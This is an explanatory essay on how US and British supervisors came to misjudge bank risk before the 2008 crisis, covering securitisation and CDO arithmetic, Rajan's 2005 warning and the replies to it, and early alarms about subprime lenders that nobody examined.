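# Warnings before the 2008 financial crisis, and whether supervisors lost their understanding gradually or suddenly

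## Bank supervision before 2008 and what it means to lose understanding

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 began in the American mortgage market and spread to banks, insurers and investment funds around the world. *Financial Regulation* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), called it the worst in more than 75 years. The GAO traced it largely to defaults on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records, usually at higher interest rates. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counted more than $750 billion of reported losses by September 2008 and thought the total could reach $1.4 trillion.

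For years before the 2008 financial crisis, some economists, regulators and consumer advocates warned that lending and finance were riskier than officials believed. Many of those officials were supervisors, a term for the official bodies, and their examiners, that check whether financial firms are sound and follow the rules. By early 2009, senior supervisors in the United States and Britain were conceding that their methods or assumptions had failed. It is less clear when supervisors lost their understanding of the firms they oversaw, whether they lost it gradually or suddenly, and whether anyone could have noticed in time.

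### Who supervised whom

Almost a dozen federal agencies and hundreds of state agencies supervised American finance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised nearly 1,700 banks with national charters. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised nearly 900 state-chartered banks that had joined it, as well as the holding companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, supervised the remaining 5,200 or so state-chartered banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw savings institutions (thrifts) and their parent companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw firms that trade securities. States supervised insurers, mortgage brokers and independent mortgage lenders. No agency was responsible for assessing risk across the whole system, and large parts of the derivatives market had no supervisor.

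A bank could choose its federal supervisor by choosing its charter. *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010), a preliminary report by staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, describes the arrangement. At Citigroup, for example, the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company, the Comptroller supervised the main bank and the SEC supervised the securities business. A 1999 law required the Federal Reserve to rely as far as it could on the other agencies' examinations. Critics complained that banks could shop for the most lenient supervisor and that gaps opened between agencies. Defenders answered that two supervisors were more likely than one to spot trouble at a complicated firm.

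Less fragmented supervision would probably not have been enough to protect the United States. In Britain, a single agency, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), supervised banks, insurers and securities firms, while the Bank of England and the Treasury shared responsibility for financial stability. *Banking Supervision and Regulation* concluded that these three bodies had also failed to keep the system stable.

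Examiners did the daily work of supervision. The Federal Reserve's examiners worked for its 12 regional Reserve Banks, whose supervision departments employed about 2,500 people in 2005. They inspected a firm's records, traditionally in periodic visits that judged its soundness at one point in time, and rated bank holding companies on a five-point scale. The rating covered the firm's risk management, its financial condition and the harm its other businesses might do to its bank. From the 1990s the agencies moved towards risk-focused supervision, examining a bank's own risk controls instead of checking its holdings directly.

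The Office of Thrift Supervision had only one insurance specialist in March 2007, although it oversaw the insurer AIG and several other insurance groups. Many mortgage lenders also lacked the routine federal monitoring that banks had. According to GAO, 21 of the 25 largest lenders of subprime and similar loans in 2006 were nonbanks, and they made 81% of the 25 lenders' loans by value.

### What the firms were selling

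Subprime lending grew from about 9% of new US mortgages in 2003 to 24% in 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted $600 billion of subprime loans made in 2006. Most subprime borrowers took loans whose interest rate was fixed for two or three years and could then rise sharply. Borrowers could manage this while house prices were rising and they could refinance or sell.

Few lenders kept these loans. In securitisation, a firm pools loans in a separate legal entity, which sells investors claims on the pool's payments. The firm usually divides the claims into slices called tranches. A tranche bears losses only after losses have wiped out the tranches below it, so one pool can supply both a risky investment and an apparently safe one.

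The economist Raghuram Rajan, then research director of the IMF, described a typical set of slices in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005), a paper in which he warned that finance might have made a meltdown more likely. The bottom slice takes roughly the first 3% of losses, a middle slice takes losses between 3% and 7%, and the top takes the rest. With a pool of $100 million, the slices are worth $3 million, $4 million and $93 million, and losses fall like this:

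| Loss on the pool | Bottom slice ($3m) | Middle slice ($4m) | Top slice ($93m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | loses $2m (67%) | loses nothing | loses nothing |
| 5% | loses $3m (100%) | loses $2m (50%) | loses nothing |
| 10% | loses $3m (100%) | loses $4m (100%) | loses $3m (about 3%) |

In general, if a slice covers losses from *a* to *d* and the pool loses *L*, the holder loses min(max(*L* − *a*, 0), *d* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*) of the investment. The top slice pays in full at every loss up to 7%, so neither the holder nor an examiner visiting the holder can learn from its payment record how the loans are doing.

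A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the operation. Its managers buy other debts, often the riskier slices of many mortgage pools, and cut the new pool into slices. In *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its final report, the commission recounted that rating agencies gave most of the resulting securities their highest grade, triple-A, even though the underlying debts had much lower grades. The agencies accepted the bankers' argument that the pools were diversified, so that if one mortgage security went bad, another had only a small chance of going bad at the same time.

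The argument fails badly if the pools lose money together. Suppose a CDO buys only middle slices from pools like the one above, uses the same 3% and 7% cut points, and every pool loses the same share. When the pools have lost 3.28%, each middle slice has lost 7% of its value, which wipes out the CDO's bottom and middle slices. The CDO's top slice takes every further loss. It has lost 46% of its value when the pools have lost 5%, and all of it when they have lost 7%, although the top slices of the original pools have still lost nothing. Real deals had more slices and different cut points, and pools did not move in perfect step, so these figures only illustrate how small an increase in pool losses could take a CDO's top slice from safe to worthless.

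A credit default swap (CDS) pays the buyer if a named debt defaults, in return for a regular fee. It resembles insurance, except that the buyer need not own the debt. AIG sold these swaps to investors in CDOs, which made the CDOs look almost risk-free but transferred the risk to AIG. Credit default swaps covered debt with a face value of nearly $58 trillion at the end of 2007, up from a little over $6 trillion in 2004. Dealers were still processing the trades on paper in 2005.

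Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) were separate companies, usually set up by banks, that borrowed short-term to buy long-term debt and earned the difference in interest. On the eve of the crisis there were 36, with almost $400 billion of assets, according to the commission's final report, as quoted by Crane Data. They did not appear on the parent bank's balance sheet, and the bank held little capital against them, but in practice it still bore their risk. When lenders refused to renew the short-term debt in 2007, Citigroup and Wachovia bought assets from their SIVs, although no contract required them to.

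### From 1998 to October 2008

Most of these dates come from GAO.

- 1998: The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, with positions of perhaps $100 billion, nearly collapsed. Large financial firms put in $3.6 billion so that it could wind down in order.
- 1999: The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act let banks, securities firms and insurers combine in one group.
- 2000: The Commodity Futures Modernization Act confirmed that much private trading in derivatives between large traders would stay largely unregulated.
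- 2004: The SEC opened a voluntary supervision programme, which all five of the largest investment banks joined.
- 2005: Private firms issued more mortgage securities than the government-backed agencies, $1.19 trillion against $965 billion.
- September 2006: Federal supervisors issued guidance on unconventional mortgages. Guidance on subprime loans followed in June 2007.
- August 2007: Turmoil in short-term debt markets hit the SIVs.
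- September 2007: The Bank of England gave emergency support to Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank.
- March 2008: The Federal Reserve helped to arrange the sale of the failing investment bank Bear Stearns.
- September 2008: The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.
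- October 2008: Congress approved a $700 billion rescue programme. Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, told a House committee that he had found a flaw in his view of how markets work.

### Four failures that people run together

People who say that supervisors "did not understand" the banks may mean that supervisors lacked the data, that they had data they could not interpret, that they knew of a risk but thought it harmless, or that they saw the danger and did not act. Each problem has a different remedy.

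Off-balance-sheet vehicles are the clearest case of missing data. Accounting rules required banks to disclose little about them, and in March 2008 a group of senior US financial officials concluded that supervisors had not insisted on disclosure either. One large commercial bank had more than $1 trillion in these vehicles at the end of 2007. A rule requiring banks to report on them would have helped.

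It would have helped much less with CDOs, which had no long history of prices and defaults. A group of supervisors from five countries later reported that some firms had instead used figures for ordinary corporate debt of the same rating in their models. An examiner could have had every input and output of such a model and still not known how much the bank might lose. Several banks also struggled to work out their own exposure to subprime loans.

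In a 1999 speech, Greenspan recognized the dangers of derivatives but underestimated and dismissed them. He said that derivatives might encourage trading with borrowed money and leave firms more exposed to one another's defaults, but concluded that the markets worked well without regulation. His conclusion fit a broader belief in self-correcting markets. The Global Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes the Turner Review* (2009) reports that Lord Turner, the FSA's chairman, said in March 2009 that the crisis had challenged this theory, on which earlier regulation largely rested.

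Officials saw the danger in risky mortgages but moved slowly. In late 2005 supervisors began drafting guidance on loans whose low early payments later jump. Five agencies had to agree, and by the time they finished the subprime part, many subprime lenders had gone out of business. Sometimes supervisors lacked the power to act. The SEC could not force an investment bank in its voluntary programme to fix a problem and could only expel it. At the end of 2007 the five investment banks in the programme held between $26 and $34 of assets for every dollar of capital, compared with about $13 at the five largest commercial banking groups.

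Strictly speaking, supervisors lose understanding when data are missing or misread. Dismissing a known danger is a partial loss. Officials who see a danger and fail to act have not lost understanding, though from outside it can look the same. More than one of these failures can occur at a single firm. The agency responsible for AIG had the legal authority to supervise it but almost none of the expertise, and GAO had published doubts in 2007 about whether an agency of that size should oversee such groups.

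### Onset and recognition

Onset and recognition need separate dates. Onset is the period in which supervisors lost the ability to judge the risks in front of them, and recognition is the moment when they saw, or said, that they had lost it.

Supervisors seem to have lost their understanding over a period of years. Among the largest US financial firms, the share with substantial business in more than one of banking, securities and insurance rose from 42% in 1995 to 62% in 2000. The contents of CDOs shifted over several years from corporate debt to subprime mortgage securities and then to slices of other CDOs. Private firms' share of new mortgage securities rose more abruptly, from 22% in 2003 to 46% in 2004. These figures show how fast the supervisors' job was growing. They don't measure understanding directly, so the reader has to infer that supervisors' knowledge did not keep up.

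Recognition seems much more abrupt. In a report covered by ThinkAdvisor (2004) in November, GAO wrote that the industry's strength showed that "the regulatory structure has not failed". In January 2009, GAO wrote that regulators had often failed to contain the systemic risk posed by large conglomerates, the risk that trouble at some firms spreads until the whole system stops working. GAO's concerns had changed less than its conclusion, as it had been asking for a review of the regulatory structure since 1994.

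Supervisors can lose their ability to understand a business slowly and realize it suddenly, because the two have different causes. The ability wears away through many changes, none of them decisive, but officials usually notice only when something prompts them, such as a default, a run, or a question that nobody in the room can answer. The tranche example shows how late that prompt can come. An examiner at a bank that holds only top slices sees full payment at a pool loss of 2%, and again at 5%, while the loans steadily get worse. The reverse can also happen, when a law or a merger puts a business beyond a supervisor's reach overnight and years may pass before anyone senior says so.

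Whether supervisors lose their understanding gradually or suddenly also depends on the kind of failure. A gap in their data can appear on a particular date, while misreading tends to increase as products become more complex. Supervisors can believe for a decade that a danger is harmless, then abandon that belief within a week. Where officials saw the danger all along, they had not lost their understanding of it.

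Supervisors also recognized their lack of understanding at different times. Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and one of the country's most important bank supervisors, said in 2004, three years before the crisis, that "we do not know a lot" about how financial crises would work in the new system. Asking when supervisors lost their understanding assumes that they once had it, but his admission raises the possibility that they had less to lose than is usually thought. Even when products were far simpler, more than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1980 and 1990, at a cost of about $100 billion to the deposit insurance funds.

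## Rajan's 2005 warning and the replies to it

Every August the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City holds a symposium for central bankers and economists at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The 2005 symposium was about Alan Greenspan's 18-year chairmanship of the Federal Reserve, which was about to end. In *The Greenspan Era*, the bank's own summary of the event, Kahn (2005) recorded that everyone there praised how Greenspan had steered the system. On the last day Raghuram Rajan presented his paper on whether financial development had made the world riskier.

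Rajan argued, with qualifications, that financial development had made the world riskier. He thought cheaper computing, deregulation and new kinds of investment fund had made people much better off on the whole, but had also changed what people managing others' money stood to gain from taking risks. The replies disputed different steps in his argument.

### Pay that rewards hidden risk

Rajan began with the bankers of the 1950s and 1960s, who earned mostly fixed salaries, faced little competition, and knew that depositors might run if they made bad loans. They had little to gain from taking risks and a lot to lose, so they were cautious. Rajan did not want to return to that system, which he called very inefficient and which gave borrowers and depositors little choice.

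By 2005 households held much of their savings through mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and hedge funds, whose managers had a different set of incentives. Clients are quick to invest in a fund that has beaten the market but slow to leave one that has lagged it. Rajan took this finding from research on American mutual funds by the economists Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison. Because managers usually earn more when they manage more money, a good year raises their pay by more than a bad year lowers it.

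The typical hedge fund contract works the same way. The manager receives 1% of the fund's assets plus 20% of any return above a minimum, which is often zero. On a fund of $100 million that earns nothing, the manager makes $1 million. If the manager bets the fund on a coin toss that gains or loses 20%, the fund's expected return is still zero, but the manager makes either $5 million or $1 million, an average of $3 million.

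Clients who saw such a gamble would object, so managers do best with risks that do not show up in their regular reports. Tail risks, which carry a small chance of a very large loss, suit managers well because they can pay generously for years before the loss occurs. Rajan's main example was selling guarantees against a company's default, as some insurers and pension funds had begun to do with credit derivatives.

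Such a strategy can look good for years. Suppose a manager guarantees a debt for $1 million a year, and in any year there is a 1 in 50 chance of a default that costs $60 million. The expected loss is $1.2 million a year, more than the fee, so the business loses money on average. The manager still has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a default. Until a default happens, the manager's accounts look the same to a client or supervisor as a skilled investor's.

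Rajan had some evidence that managers did this. In 1994 several American money market funds, which investors treated as riskless, came close to repaying less than investors had put in, because they had used risky derivatives to raise their returns. Hedge funds that bet on small differences between bond prices lost 2.58% on average in their worst month between 1990 and 1997. In September 1998, just after Russia defaulted, they lost 6.45%, and in October another 6.09%. Hedging gave less protection than it seemed to, because investments that had moved independently of one another in ordinary times suddenly fell together.

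Managers also have a reason to copy one another. A manager who loses money along with everyone else can blame the market and find another job, while a manager who bets against a boom may lose clients long before it ends. If most managers do this, prices can drift far from what assets are worth and stay there.

Rajan thought that tail risk and herding were most dangerous together. By herding, managers together push prices up and make a sharp fall more likely, though each may treat the fall as a remote accident. Such a fall ruins anyone who has sold guarantees against it.

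Low interest rates add to the temptation. An insurer that has promised its customers a fixed return cannot keep the promise with safe investments once rates have dropped, so it looks for riskier ones. The hedge fund contract shows the effect in numbers. Suppose the manager of the $100 million fund can either earn the safe interest rate or take a gamble that pays five percentage points more or five points less, with equal odds:

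| Safe interest rate | Manager's pay from the safe investment | Manager's average pay from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $2.2m | $2.2m |
| 1% | $1.2m | $1.6m |

At 6% the manager gains nothing on average by gambling, because the bad outcome still earns a positive return and the manager's 20% share applies to both outcomes. At 1% the bad outcome is a loss, which the manager does not share, so the gamble raises average pay by a third. Consistent with this, Rajan reported that the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for American shares, tended to fall when short-term interest rates fell.

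### Whether banks could still supply cash in a crisis

None of this need do much damage outside finance if cautious lenders still have money when the boom ends. Banks traditionally played that role, but Rajan doubted that they still could.

Banks could now sell ordinary risks, such as most of a pool of mortgages, to investment managers. This gave banks a reason to create whatever the managers wanted to buy, including what Rajan called risky "interest-only" mortgages. To reassure buyers, a bank usually kept the slice that takes the first losses, and it filled the balance-sheet space freed by the sales with newer and more complicated risks. Rajan compared the risk banks still held to the tip of an iceberg of risk they had created.

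In 1998 banks had done their traditional job well. Investors stopped buying many companies' short-term debt after the Russian default, and those companies drew on emergency credit lines from their banks. Nervous investors moved cash into the same banks, which they trusted, and the banks could lend it out.

This worked only because investors did not suspect the banks themselves. By 2005 banks were relying on active markets to hedge their complicated positions, and some of these hedges required them to trade more as prices moved more. In a crisis they would need cash when it was scarcest. If banks had also lost money on loans, and nobody knew which banks had, only a few banks above suspicion would attract the cash. The others might stop lending to one another, and Rajan wrote that a full-blown financial crisis could follow.

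### Rajan's evidence and his proposals

Rajan used data to test one part of this argument, whether selling risk had made banks safer. For American banks between 1981 and 2003, he predicted each year's earnings from the previous year's and found that the prediction errors had not become smaller. For banks in six rich countries, he looked at distance to default, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between the value of a bank's assets and the point at which it could not pay its debts. This had not improved either, though banks had more capital than before. American bank shares had also become cheaper relative to their earnings than other shares, which he took as a sign that investors saw bank earnings as riskier.

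In *The Greenspan Era*, the text of his talk, Rajan (2005) put the first result more strongly, saying that the volatility of bank earnings had increased over twenty years. In the written paper, he said only that it had not fallen. The weaker wording is safer because the measure fluctuates so much.

Even so, these figures could not have settled the matter. They are evidence against the reassuring view that banks had passed their risks to others, but they are weak evidence about tail risk, because by Rajan's reasoning a tail risk leaves earnings smooth until the loss comes. He admitted that nobody would know whether his worries were serious until something tested the system.

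Rajan's proposals were mild. He wanted central banks to change interest rates at a measured pace, avoid keeping them very low for long, and look beyond banks when judging how much credit there is. He also wanted supervisors to extend their oversight to hedge funds, whose joint behaviour could matter even if each fund was small. He doubted that capital requirements worked well against losses that almost never happen, and he thought disclosure was of limited use when a firm's positions were complex and changed daily.

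His main suggestion in the talk was that managers should invest perhaps 10% of their pay in the assets they manage and leave it there until a year after they quit. In one database, 811 of 2,364 hedge fund managers already reported investing in their own funds, and the median stake among the 179 who gave a figure was 7% of the fund. Rajan conceded that his suggestion would not solve the whole problem, since the partners of Long-Term Capital Management had owned large stakes in their fund and still brought it to the edge of collapse.

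An examiner can assess a small bank that keeps its loans by looking at the loans. Rajan argued that for a firm that trades actively, a sample of today's positions reveals little about its total risk. The examiner would have to know every position and the firm's whole trading strategy, which would be prohibitively expensive, and the knowledge would be out of date almost immediately. He recommended that supervisors instead study the firm's risk models and risk management, and require it to calculate its losses under bad scenarios.

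That is close to the risk-focused supervision that American agencies had practised since the 1990s. Rajan, one of the best-known critics of the system in 2005, thought that supervisors could no longer check the large trading firms directly, and so he was advising them to rely on the approach they were already using. He also warned that investors had come to rely on a few public signals, and noted in a footnote that buyers of CDOs relied on credit ratings that could mislead them.

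### Kohn and the Greenspan doctrine

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gave the first reply in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn 2005). He began with what he called the Greenspan doctrine. As he described it, Greenspan believed that private interest and new technology would advance general welfare as long as the wider economy was stable. In this view, securitisation and derivatives let firms spread their risks and choose the ones they wanted, making firms sturdier and the whole system better able to absorb shocks.

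Greenspan's doctrine allowed for market mistakes and for swings between complacency and gloom. But he thought the precautions firms take against one another, which he called private regulation, usually worked well. He believed government rules could weaken these precautions by making people feel safe. He considered such rules justified where private caution was likely to be weak, for instance because the government insured deposits, or where small savers could not protect themselves.

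Kohn added that it helps to have regulated and unregulated markets side by side, and that several supervisors for the same function could be better than one, even at some risk that they would compete to be lenient. On this view, it was not a failing that officials knew little about a large private market in derivatives, because they had chosen to leave it to its traders, who supposedly had better reasons to understand it.

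Kohn's first argument against Rajan was that more risk in the world does not necessarily mean more systemic risk. If financial innovation moves risk to investors who want it, companies can pay for bolder projects, and some investors will lose more money than before without necessarily bringing down the system. This was a fair point, and Rajan's paper does need to explain how large private losses could lead to general collapse. Rajan's explanation was his doubt about banks in a crisis, and Kohn did not reply to it in detail.

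Kohn then pointed out that output and inflation in rich countries had varied much less over the previous twenty years, and he thought financial innovation had probably helped. Rajan had anticipated this argument by remarking that a lack of volatility does not mean a lack of risk, and simple arithmetic supports him. If the chance of a crisis is 2% a year, the chance of avoiding one for twenty years is about 67%. If the annual chance has doubled to 4%, the chance of avoiding one for twenty years is still about 44%. Twenty quiet years therefore favour the lower figure by only about three to two, and someone with good reasons to expect a doubling should hardly change their mind.

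His best evidence was what had happened between 2001 and 2003. Share prices collapsed, companies defaulted and lenders demanded much higher interest from risky borrowers, yet the recession was mild. Banks kept lending, and many borrowers could also raise money elsewhere. The system's survival of these shocks was better evidence of its strength than a quiet year would have been.

Rajan had already questioned whether such shocks had struck in the right places to test the system, since a loss in credit markets may do more harm than an equal loss in shares. Kohn could answer that 2001–03 had brought defaults too. Neither noted that most of these defaults were on company debt. House prices had kept rising, so the episode did not test mortgages. Given what people knew in 2005, it was still reasonable to count 2001–03 in the system's favour, though it deserved less weight than Kohn gave it.

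Kohn also argued that if herding had become more common, asset prices should have become more volatile over 25 years, and they had not clearly done so. This is a sensible test of herding, because Rajan's theory does predict larger swings. Kohn added that option prices showed investors expected volatility to stay low, but this evidence could equally support Rajan's view. Rajan's complaint was that investors were underestimating rare disasters, and if they were, option prices would have implied the same low volatility.

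Kohn then turned to Japan, which he said had suffered the worst financial strains of any industrial economy over the previous fifteen years while keeping to the bank-based model that Rajan found safest. He saw this as a good reason not to go back to a system dominated by banks. Rajan had not proposed going back, however, and had said in the paper that he wanted to make the new system work better.

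Kohn also thought that a central bank could deal with a market crisis more easily than a banking crisis. In a market crisis it can add cash and cut interest rates for everybody, without rescuing particular banks, which would encourage others to be careless. The Federal Reserve had done roughly this in 1987, 1998 and 2001, and the economy had come through each time, so his argument had respectable support in 2005.

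But the argument assumed that banks would be sound, short of cash but not of capital. From August 2007 the Federal Reserve did what Kohn had described, adding cash and cutting rates, but Lehman Brothers still failed in September 2008. Banks had lost money on assets that they still owned or had to take back, and cheaper borrowing could not make up those losses. Rajan had also objected that rescues with low interest rates take money from savers and encourage the next round of risk-taking.

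On pay, Kohn expected investors and employers to protect their own interests. Many investors were professionals with legal duties to their own clients, and most fund managers worked for institutions that wanted to keep a good reputation. He warned that rules on pay would be easy to evade and might backfire. He cited Congress's 1993 change to the tax treatment of executive pay, after which companies moved to stock options that many people blamed for some of the corporate scandals that followed. His practical warning was sound, but his reliance on employers' long-term interest was less convincing. Rajan had explained that a firm's existing investors might like a manager who chased quick returns, because the new money this attracted would lower their own costs.

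Kohn ended by accepting that people might think the economy more stable than it was, or might expect too much of central banks. According to Kahn, Greenspan also cautioned at the symposium that investors had become complacent about rising asset prices and were asking for too little reward for risk, and that history "has not dealt kindly" with what follows long periods of this kind. He expected the housing boom to "simmer down". So leading officials were aware of the danger in general terms but expected the system to survive it.

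### Summers and Shin

The sharpest objection came from Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, who spoke from the floor. According to the discussion record published by the Kansas City Fed (2005), he said he had once briefly supported a Tobin tax, a small tax on currency trades, but had repented. He found the paper's "slightly Luddite premise" largely misguided, likening Rajan to the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century.

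Summers compared finance to transport. People once moved about under their own power, then used vehicles they owned, and then relied more and more on vehicles that others owned and ran for them. They came to travel far more as a result. Summers seems to concede a good deal to Rajan here, since an aeroplane passenger depends on strangers and can die in a worse accident than a walker, but the comparison also raises the question of whether anyone would want to go back to walking.

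Summers's aviation analogy is a persuasive defence of financial innovation, and Rajan agreed with it. It is less useful for answering Rajan's question, because a plane crash does not usually cause other planes to crash. Rajan was worried about a system in which one firm's loss forces another to sell, and the sale then hurts a third. Summers accepted that such feedback was a danger in financial markets. Aviation is also one of the most closely inspected industries in the world, so the analogy is a poor argument against closer supervision of finance.

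Hyun Song Shin, then a professor at the London School of Economics, was the other official discussant. In *Commentary*, Shin (2005) said he had more sympathy than Kohn with Rajan's diagnosis. He described liquidity, the ease with which people can sell, as a public good that comes from people wanting to do different things. When everyone wants to sell at once, nobody can find a buyer, however many traders there are. Shin agreed with Rajan that financial development had made this failure worse in some ways.

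He gave the sceptics the example of the Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge that opened in 2000 and closed within days because it swayed. Engineers found that walkers had adjusted their steps to the movement, which made them push from side to side together and increased the sway. A test with a few people on the bridge, or with a crowd walking out of step, would have found nothing wrong. Each walker was sensibly trying not to fall over, and traders who cut their losses when prices drop are in much the same position.

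Shin's point also reveals a weakness in Kohn's reply. Kohn reasoned that a system with more participants, each holding the risks that suit it, must be sturdier. That is true if the participants act independently, but Rajan and Shin both gave reasons why they might not. Neither the calm of the 1990s nor the mild recession of 2001 could show how participants would behave in a crisis that hit them all at once.

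### What Rajan did and did not foresee

After the crisis people often treated the paper as a prophecy. In *Last laugh for the luddite*, a column in the *Independent*, Chu called Rajan's claim to have foreseen the crisis "unimpeachable". This is nearly right about the mechanism. In August 2007 banks became afraid to lend to one another because they did not know who held the bad mortgage securities, much as Rajan had described. He had also predicted that banks would honour promises they were not legally bound to keep, to protect their reputations, and Citigroup did so when it took back assets from its SIVs. The insurers he described, which sold guarantees against default, sound very like AIG.

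Rajan was less successful at predicting where the trouble would come from. Most of the paper concerns investment managers, especially hedge funds, and the hot money they pour into emerging markets. The firms that nearly brought down the system in 2008 were commercial banks, investment banks, an insurer and two government-backed mortgage companies. Rajan expected banks to suffer through the first-loss slices they kept, but much of the damage came through the top slices, which nearly everyone considered safe. He mentioned only in passing that insurers and pension funds held such slices and would lose money in a serious downturn.

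The paper does not mention subprime lending. It mentions interest-only mortgages twice, once as an example of what banks might sell in a boom and once as something supervisors could caution small banks about. In the talk, Rajan named high house prices around the world as one source of concern, a few lines after saying that financial markets were in "extremely healthy shape".

Rajan did not forecast a crisis. He gave no date, and he wrote that the new system might create a greater, "albeit still small", probability of a catastrophic meltdown. He did not claim to know how large that probability was, and he thought that any weighing of costs against benefits would be subjective for the time being. Kohn and Summers therefore rejected a theory of how things could go wrong, not a prediction of 2008. The theory rested on indirect evidence, and Rajan himself said it could not yet be confirmed.

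Supervisors were wrong to be reassured by the lack of confirmation for Rajan's warning. Even without believing him, they could have investigated where the banks' risks had gone and whether several large firms would need to sell the same assets in the same week. According to Kahn, the participants agreed that financial stability was important but disagreed about whether markets had become riskier and whether new kinds of regulation were desirable.

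### Three other warnings

Rajan was not the first to raise such concerns. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets, asked publicly whether privately traded derivatives needed closer oversight, including whether dealers should have to register, keep records and report their trades. Greenspan, the Treasury secretary Robert Rubin and the chairman of the SEC opposed her, and Congress stopped her agency from acting. Her warning was about missing data, and she did not forecast how a crisis would unfold. By 2005 Rubin was a director of Citigroup, and he gave the luncheon address at Jackson Hole.

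The investor Warren Buffett had been blunter in early 2003, when he called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction" in a published letter to his shareholders. He argued that a few big dealers had taken on a great deal of credit risk and traded heavily with one another, so trouble at one could spread quickly to the rest. He also complained that firms could report imaginary profits on contracts whose value they had estimated themselves. His warning comes closer than Rajan's paper to describing how dealers and AIG were entangled in 2008, though, like Rajan, he gave no date, and he said little about mortgages.

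Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had spoken at Jackson Hole in 2003. Rajan summarised what Borio and his colleagues had argued: when inflation is low, a credit boom no longer pushes up the price of ordinary goods, so a central bank that watches only those prices will not try to stop it, and the boom feeds into asset prices. Rajan thought this explanation and his own could both be true.

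Of the four warnings, Borio and White's was the easiest to turn into a routine check. A central bank can measure credit growth and compare it with past growth, but it could not do the same for the hidden tail risks Rajan described. The measure would have given officials a reason to worry about a whole economy, without showing which firms were in danger or what their CDOs contained.

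## The early alarms about subprime lending and what officials did with them

Rajan warned in 2005 about finance in general and hardly touched on mortgages. By then, people inside the American government had been raising concerns about subprime loans for seven years. Most worried about how lenders treated borrowers, or about losses at particular banks, and none described how the whole financial system might fail. But they knew the loans better than Rajan did, and they took their concerns to officials with some power to act.

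### Losses at subprime lenders

Ellen Seidman, who ran the Office of Thrift Supervision, told a House committee in February 2000 that her office had begun warning about subprime lending in June 1998. According to the news organisation ProPublica, which quoted her testimony, she said her staff had been watching such loans closely for several years. She was concerned about the risk to lenders.

Events soon supported her. After Russia defaulted in August 1998 and Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, investors became much less willing to buy subprime securities, and lenders that depended on selling them ran short of cash. One such lender, Southern Pacific Funding of Oregon, reported fairly good results in August, told investors about adverse market conditions in September, and filed for bankruptcy a week later, according to *Subprime Lending*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry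 Commission's final report.

Two insured institutions failed as well. Keystone, a small national bank in West Virginia, had kept the first-loss slices of its securitisations in amounts far greater than its capital, and its managers had grossly overstated the slices' value. The Comptroller of the Currency closed it in September 1999. Superior Bank, a thrift that Seidman's agency supervised, was one of the most aggressive subprime lenders. It failed in 2001 after overvaluing the same kind of slice, three years after the agency began warning about subprime lending.

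In March 1999 the four agencies that supervised banks and thrifts issued joint guidance telling them to hold more capital against subprime loans and warning that investors could quickly become less willing to take risks. In January 2001 the agencies asked for one and a half to three times the capital that similar ordinary loans would need. Any institution whose subprime programme exceeded 25% of its core capital could expect closer scrutiny.

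Supervisors saw a danger at banks and thrifts and responded with guidance. Examiners use guidance to judge a bank, but it doesn't bind the bank as a rule would. This guidance also reflected the losses of 1998 to 2001, which had fallen on first-loss slices and on lenders that ran out of cash. That experience gave examiners little reason to worry about triple-A slices. The guidance also did not apply to most subprime lenders, because they were not banks.

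### The lenders that nobody examined

Edward Gramlich, an economist who was a governor of the Federal Reserve from 1997 to 2005 and chaired its committee on consumer affairs for most of that time, quantified this gap in an April 2000 speech in Syracuse, New York. In the speech, *Predatory Lending*, Gramlich (2000) used a list of subprime lenders that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had compiled for 1998.

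| Type of lender | Number | Share | Federal oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lenders | 168 | 70% | Federal Trade Commission only |
| Banks, thrifts and their subsidiaries | 36 | 15% | Bank supervisors |
| Other lenders in bank holding companies | 35 | 15% | Federal Reserve supervised the parent, but the lender had some freedom from it |
| Total | 239 | 100% | |

These figures count lenders, not loans, so they don't show that independent mortgage companies made 70% of subprime loans. But those companies did make more than half of them in 2004 and 2005.

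The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was not equipped to supervise 168 lenders. Its officials told congressional auditors in 1999 that it was a law enforcement agency, not a regulator. It investigated particular firms, mostly on its own initiative, but did not routinely send examiners to inspect lenders' books. It also had limited resources for a very broad jurisdiction.

The Federal Reserve did have legal authority to examine the 35 lenders in holding companies, but in January 1998 its board formally adopted a policy of not conducting routine consumer examinations of holding companies' nonbank subsidiaries and of not investigating consumer complaints about them. According to Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission staff, the board said this had been its practice all along.

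Congress's auditors challenged the policy the next year. GAO's *Large Bank Mergers* (1999), requested by two House members, reviewed six mergers between bank holding companies. Consumer groups had complained to the Federal Reserve about abusive subprime lending in five of them, alleging hidden fees, aggressive debt collection, and steering of minority borrowers towards the holding company's more expensive lender. One organisation claimed that a holding company had deliberately kept its mortgage lender outside its bank to escape examination, and called the result a regulatory "blindspot".

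Federal Reserve officials gave the auditors three reasons for their policy: the main lending laws made the FTC chiefly responsible for these companies, routine examinations would be expensive, and it would be uneven to examine lenders in holding companies when nobody examined their independent competitors.

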